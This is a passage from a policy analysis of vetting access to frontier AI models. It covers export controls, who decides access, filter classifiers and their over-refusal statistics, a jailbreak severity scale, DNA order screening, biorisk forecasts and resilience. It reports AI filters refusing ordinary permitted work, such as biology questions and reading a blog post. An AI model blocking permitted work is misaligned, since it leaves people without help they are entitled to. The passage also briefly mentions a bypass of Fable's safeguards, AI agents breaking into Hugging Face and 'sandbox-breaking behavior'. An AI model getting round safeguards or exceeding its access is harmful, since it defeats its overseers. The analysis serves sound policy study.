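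How much these alternatives weaken the controls depends on what foreign users switch to. If Britain built a closed frontier model and vetted the people who used its hacking capabilities, attackers would gain little, although Washington would lose some leverage. A move to downloadable models would weaken the controls much more. If a bank in São Paulo switched from Claude to its own copy of Qwen, Anthropic would have no control over how the bank used it. The bank's purchases would also help fund the Chinese AI ecosystem that American officials are trying to hold back.

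Few of these projects will match Mythos in the short run, so the United States can probably restrict its best models once or twice without losing many foreign users for good, but the threat gets weaker each time it is used on allies.

### The power to grant access

Vetting gives the people who pass it an advantage. Suppose two security firms compete to protect the same hospitals, and only one is approved to use a model that can find flaws no human has noticed. The approved firm will probably win most of the contracts, even if the other has better staff. It can then point to those contracts when it applies for access to the next model. RUSI suggests that developers also benefit, because a close relationship with the security agencies can help them win government work.

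The government also has access to the models. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, but the agency spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from learning about a flaw before the software's maker does. The June order requires rules on how the government may use the models it receives, but the public cannot read those rules.

Whoever controls access can use it to reward friends and punish enemies. Conner gives three hypothetical examples. Under a secret process, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. A president could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Officials could also demand changes to a model's responses on political topics as an unwritten condition of its release.

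The evidence that the government retaliated against Anthropic is mixed. The company had been fighting the Pentagon for months when the government acted against it, which makes retaliation plausible. But OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, also had to hold back a model with similar capabilities. That suggests officials were worried about the capabilities themselves. The government treated OpenAI much more gently, giving it time to plan and leaving about 20 customers connected, though OpenAI had also been more willing to cooperate. Conner himself accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos, and that presidents may need a temporary power to do so.

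Leaving access decisions to the companies would put this power in their hands. Anthropic alone chose the first users of Mythos, and it could have favoured its own customers or investors. A company also earns money from each user it admits, while strangers would suffer most of the harm if one of those users attacked a power grid. Commercial pressure can affect safety decisions. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

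Companies also know less than governments about foreign spies, and Anthropic may have had no way to check the South Korean firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Voters can remove a government that abuses its power over access, whereas an applicant rejected by OpenAI can only complain or try a competitor. The case for a government role is therefore fairly strong, but a role that outsiders cannot examine is much harder to defend.

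### What a fair process would need

De Mooy accepts that the government can reasonably review powerful models before release. She asks whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress can find out how the review works, and proposes several ways to test this.

Developers should be able to predict from published criteria whether a model will need a review. Export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their testing methods secret. The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which De Mooy would use only to decide which models to test for capabilities. The government could also publish what it looks for in a trusted partner, as Anthropic already does for penetration testers.

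The June order allows "up to 30 days" of early access but does not specify when that period starts, whether officials can extend it or what happens when it ends. De Mooy wants the company to be free to release the model at the deadline unless officials invoke a specific law to stop it. This is sensible for a hosted model, which the company can still withdraw if testers find a danger after the deadline, but it would be reckless for a very dangerous open-weight model.

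A company cannot fix a problem that officials will not describe, as Anthropic complained in June. But giving full reasons is sometimes dangerous, because it could reveal to a foreign spy agency how officials identified its front company. De Mooy would let officials remove the sensitive parts from their written reasons, but would still require them to state the standard they applied and what the company could do to get the restriction lifted.

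Decisions should be open to appeal, and someone other than the original decision-maker should be able to overturn them. Conner wants access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the oversight so that people can question its decisions in public. Appeals would have to be quick, because a company's model would be outdated after six months.

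These proposals mainly protect developers. A hospital or researcher refused access needs much the same protections, but has less money to fight for them and may not know whether the company or the government made the decision. The simplest remedy would be to require whoever refused access to identify themselves, give a reason and name someone independent who can review the decision.

Strict rules can also be public. The EU's AI Act, for example, openly sets out the AI Office's legal powers to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. De Mooy suggests that the United States could at least publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Similar figures for users, broken down by country and size of organisation, would show whether small hospitals and foreign researchers were getting access.

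## Could other safeguards replace vetting?

Vetting is only one way to make misuse harder. AI companies can filter everyone's requests, DNA suppliers can check what people order, software makers can fix flaws faster, and governments can test models or supervise the companies that build them. Together these measures could greatly reduce the number of people who need vetting, but not to zero, because filters and DNA screening stop specialists as well as attackers, and someone then has to tell them apart.

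### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are small AI systems that check users' requests to Fable and its replies. Soon after Fable returned in July 2026, Anthropic described how the classifiers should treat four kinds of cybersecurity request.

| Kind of request | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
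| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, investigating a break-in | Allow |

The filter will misjudge some requests, so Anthropic also blocks many that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". If the filter blocked only clearly dangerous requests, an attacker could get dangerous help by rewording one slightly. With a wide margin, rewording usually gets the attacker only something low-risk, such as a flaw that other models could also find.

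Fable 5 had a much larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model. At launch its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users ran into them constantly. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable rejected anything remotely connected to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. An independent tester, seconds0, gave Fable 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The filters blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. Opus 4.8, the weaker model that took over blocked requests, answered all 120, so users would still have got answers to the blocked questions.

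The filter that Anthropic added in late June to end the export controls made matters worse for programmers, but since then the false alarms have fallen a long way:

- In August, an update cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).
- In September, Fable 5.1 cut cybersecurity blocks by about 60% per session for programmers, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This was partly because Anthropic began to allow searches for software flaws.
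- In November, Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by another 60% and biology blocks by 40%, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

If these measurements are comparable, Fable now blocks about 84% fewer cybersecurity requests than it did in July, and 91% fewer biology requests than at its launch. Anthropic says the latest filters are as hard to bypass as the previous ones.

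A company can also look for misuse after the model has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates the safety of each conversation it has just had. On Fable 5, this flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger filter rated as high priority, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A company with a million harmless conversations a day would get 10,000 false alarms, so it could use the ratings to choose which conversations to investigate, but not which users to ban. Such monitoring suits hacking campaigns, which can last for weeks. It is less useful if the harm lies in a single answer about a virus, because the user already has the answer.

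### How serious is a jailbreak?

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge whether Amazon's bypass of Fable's safeguards was serious. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that scores jailbreaks on four criteria, and it is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
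| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and give the jailbreak level 0.

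Capability gain depends on what else an attacker could use at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would get level 0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The criterion is close to 1 − s in the earlier calculation, the share of harm that would not happen otherwise. A jailbreak of Fable will therefore become less serious as open-weight models catch up, even if Fable stays the same.

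Amazon's bypass would probably rate 0 by this standard, since every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Some caution about the scale is warranted, because Anthropic drafted it just after a dispute in which it had made that same argument. The scale also rates only the jailbreak that somebody has found, so a low score would not have settled officials' worry in June about what else the same technique might unlock.

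### Why better filters still leave people to vet

Many of the requests Fable blocks are false alarms, such as a pupil's biology question, and a more accurate filter would let them through. But when a penetration tester asks for a working exploit, the filter correctly flags the request as dangerous. Whether it is acceptable depends only on who is asking and whether they have permission. Anthropic says it expects to block such work in Fable "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

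Biology has the same problem. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. After all the improvements to its filters, Fable still blocks most biology research, as well as penetration testing and exploit writing.

This is why Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted users versions with fewer refusals. Vetting also depends on filters, because nobody would apply for Mythos if Fable, which is open to everyone, gave the same help. As filters improve, fewer people have a reason to apply, and the remaining applicants are those whose work most resembles an attack.

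An AI company can avoid some of this vetting by running the model on the customer's behalf, as Anthropic does when it scans code and returns a list of flaws. This works for a firm that wants to fix its own software, but it is much less useful to a tester who has to prove that an attack works, or to a virologist whose next question depends on the result of their last experiment.

### Checking orders for DNA

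Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA as well as instructions, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist suppliers. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that securing this trade would close off one of the main routes from AI to catastrophe.

On 5 November 2026 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences, both of which had been voluntary. The policy will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

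The biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but pointed to two gaps. Suppliers need to screen only sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the letters of DNA), so an attacker might order shorter pieces from several suppliers. The policy also covers only researchers with federal money, which a terrorist is unlikely to have. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that it doesn't cover the benchtop machines already in use or ways of making a pathogen that don't require new DNA.

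Congress could cover the remaining customers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends. In January, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* calls this screening a "stopgap" until the government has a fuller system. A U.S. law would not bind foreign suppliers, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that they may adopt the rules anyway to sell to the United States.

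DNA screening still requires vetting people. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so when an order matches such a virus, the supplier has to decide whether the customer should have it. The sponsors of the Senate bill want suppliers to "know who their customers are and how they will use genetic material", according to Senator Cotton's office. But DNA suppliers have far fewer customers to vet than AI companies, and their checks work just as well against an attacker who got instructions from an open-weight model or a textbook.

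*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A third target is to keep attackers from learning which companies are lax. If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. An attacker who tried three suppliers at random would still have a 63% chance of finding one that missed it, unless the police intervened after the first refusal. Suppliers would therefore need to share or report suspicious orders.

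AI is also making the sequences harder to recognise. Many screening systems compare an order with a list of known threats, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes the results as uneven. An attacker could use a biological AI model to design a protein that works like a toxin but looks different. Newer screening tools are designed to predict what a sequence does. Google DeepMind has shown that it can put a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without damaging them, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A watermark could help suppliers trace designs from cooperative developers, but an attacker would presumably choose a tool that doesn't add one.

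### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

The best-known estimate of how much these measures could help comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how AI and various safeguards would change that likelihood. The table gives the experts' median answers, from the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

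| Scenario | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last scenario, AI companies keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, while the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts thought this would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Reducing the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points would save an average of at least 850 lives a year.

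None of these safeguards checks the identity of AI users, so the study is some of the best support for the view that other measures could replace such checks. But it assumes that no frontier model is open-weight, which is no longer realistic. The DNA half of the package also includes vetting, and the study does not show how much of the benefit comes from it. The estimates are informed guesses about events with few precedents. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

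Newer evidence is clearer but still inconclusive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI could match or outperform experts on biology tasks performed on a computer. But in Active Site's laboratory trial, AI had not clearly helped novices do the physical work. Forecasters' views of the risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. If AI has given novices the knowledge they lacked but has not removed the practical obstacles, controls on materials become more important relative to controls on AI's answers.

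### Testing models and regulating companies

Governments could also regulate developers instead of vetting users. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes requiring developers to have every frontier model tested before release and barring the release of any model that fails. The tests could be run by CAISI, whose $15 million budget Sexton wants Congress to raise to at least $100 million a year, or by private auditors licensed by the government. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but a president could interfere with its decisions. The White House would have less influence over private auditors, but they would be less independent of the AI companies, which would pay them.

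A test can keep a dangerous model away from everyone, including attackers, but it is little help when a model is valuable to some users and others would misuse it, because it doesn't identify which users are which. Sexton accepts this, since the proposal includes tiered release, which gives each model first to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure and would require somebody to decide who qualifies.

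Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of models. Their example is a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They argue that thresholds based on a model's features go out of date too quickly. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at programming. A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would reward companies for not looking for them.

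An AI company, like a bank, can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight through its own failures, whereas a drug does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. The AI company might guard its secrets badly or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. Rules for the whole company could cover these failures, which tests of a finished model would miss.

Regulating a company affects its malicious users only indirectly, for instance if the rules require account monitoring. It does nothing about people who use a model from a foreign developer or a firm that spends less than $1 billion. It would also probably lead to more background checks, because Ball and Ramakrishnan cite poor employee vetting as a problem regulators should be able to address.

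### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against controlling access in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think society should become better at withstanding misuse (resilience) instead of trying to keep capable AI out of the wrong hands (nonproliferation). A request for a marketing email doesn't show whether the user plans to use it for fraud, so they would put the main defences where attacks take place. Email providers, for example, can scan for scams whether a person or an AI wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider nonproliferation brittle because it concentrates AI in a few companies, so one leak or failure can undo the whole policy and expose a society that is less prepared because it relied on preventing leaks.

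Defences of this kind have a large advantage over vetting, which deals only with strangers who ask for access. Fixing a flaw protects a hospital against a vetted customer who turns malicious, a thief with stolen weights, a teenager with a downloaded model, and an AI agent that attacks on its own initiative.

Firefox offers some evidence that resilience can work. Mozilla has spent 2026 searching the browser for flaws with successive Claude models, and its engineer Brian Grinstead says each round has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But he also says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Flaws therefore remain, and the next model may find more of them.

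The main objection is that some attacks happen faster than any defence can respond. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, for example, could be ready before the fix had reached users. According to SecurityBrief US, some analysts see a growing gap between how fast AI can write exploits and how fast organisations can respond. Browsers can update themselves, but the software in a hospital scanner or a water plant may go unchanged for years.

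The gap is far wider in biology. AI may speed up the search for vaccines, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's uses in defence deserve at least as much attention as the threat. Even so, a contagious virus would keep spreading during the years it can take to provide a vaccine. Resilience works best when society can survive the first few attacks and learn from them, but the first biological attack might kill millions if it caused a severe pandemic.

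Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that access controls should not be the main defence against ordinary hacking and fraud. Their argument is weaker for biology, where the defences that could make controls unnecessary don't exist yet.

### Which measure suits which danger?

| Danger | Most useful measures | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on known software flaws | Basic security and faster updates | Equipment that nobody can easily update |
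| Attacks on new software flaws | Filters, and defenders who find the flaws first | Open-weight models with similar skills |
| A novice making a known virus | Filters and DNA screening | Suppliers that don't screen |
| An expert designing a new virus | Filters with vetted exceptions, and DNA screening that predicts function | An expert with a genuine post and a hidden motive |
| Theft of weights | Computer security, staff checks and limits on access | A recruit with a clean record |

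Vetting adds very little protection against attacks that exploit known software flaws. Basic security would have stopped nearly all the attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn, and attackers can use cheap models that nobody vets. Updating old hospital computers would probably prevent more harm than spending the same money on checking users' passports.

Vetting is hardest to replace where legitimate users need exactly what an attacker wants, as with penetration testers, some virologists, and laboratories that order parts of dangerous viruses. Even a very accurate filter can't distinguish these users from attackers by what they request. A company or supplier must therefore either check who they are or refuse them all, which would harm security and medicine.

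A company would also find it hard to avoid checking staff who can copy the weights or switch off the filters. Encryption and two-person approval reduce how much it has to trust any one of them, but someone still has to control the encryption keys.
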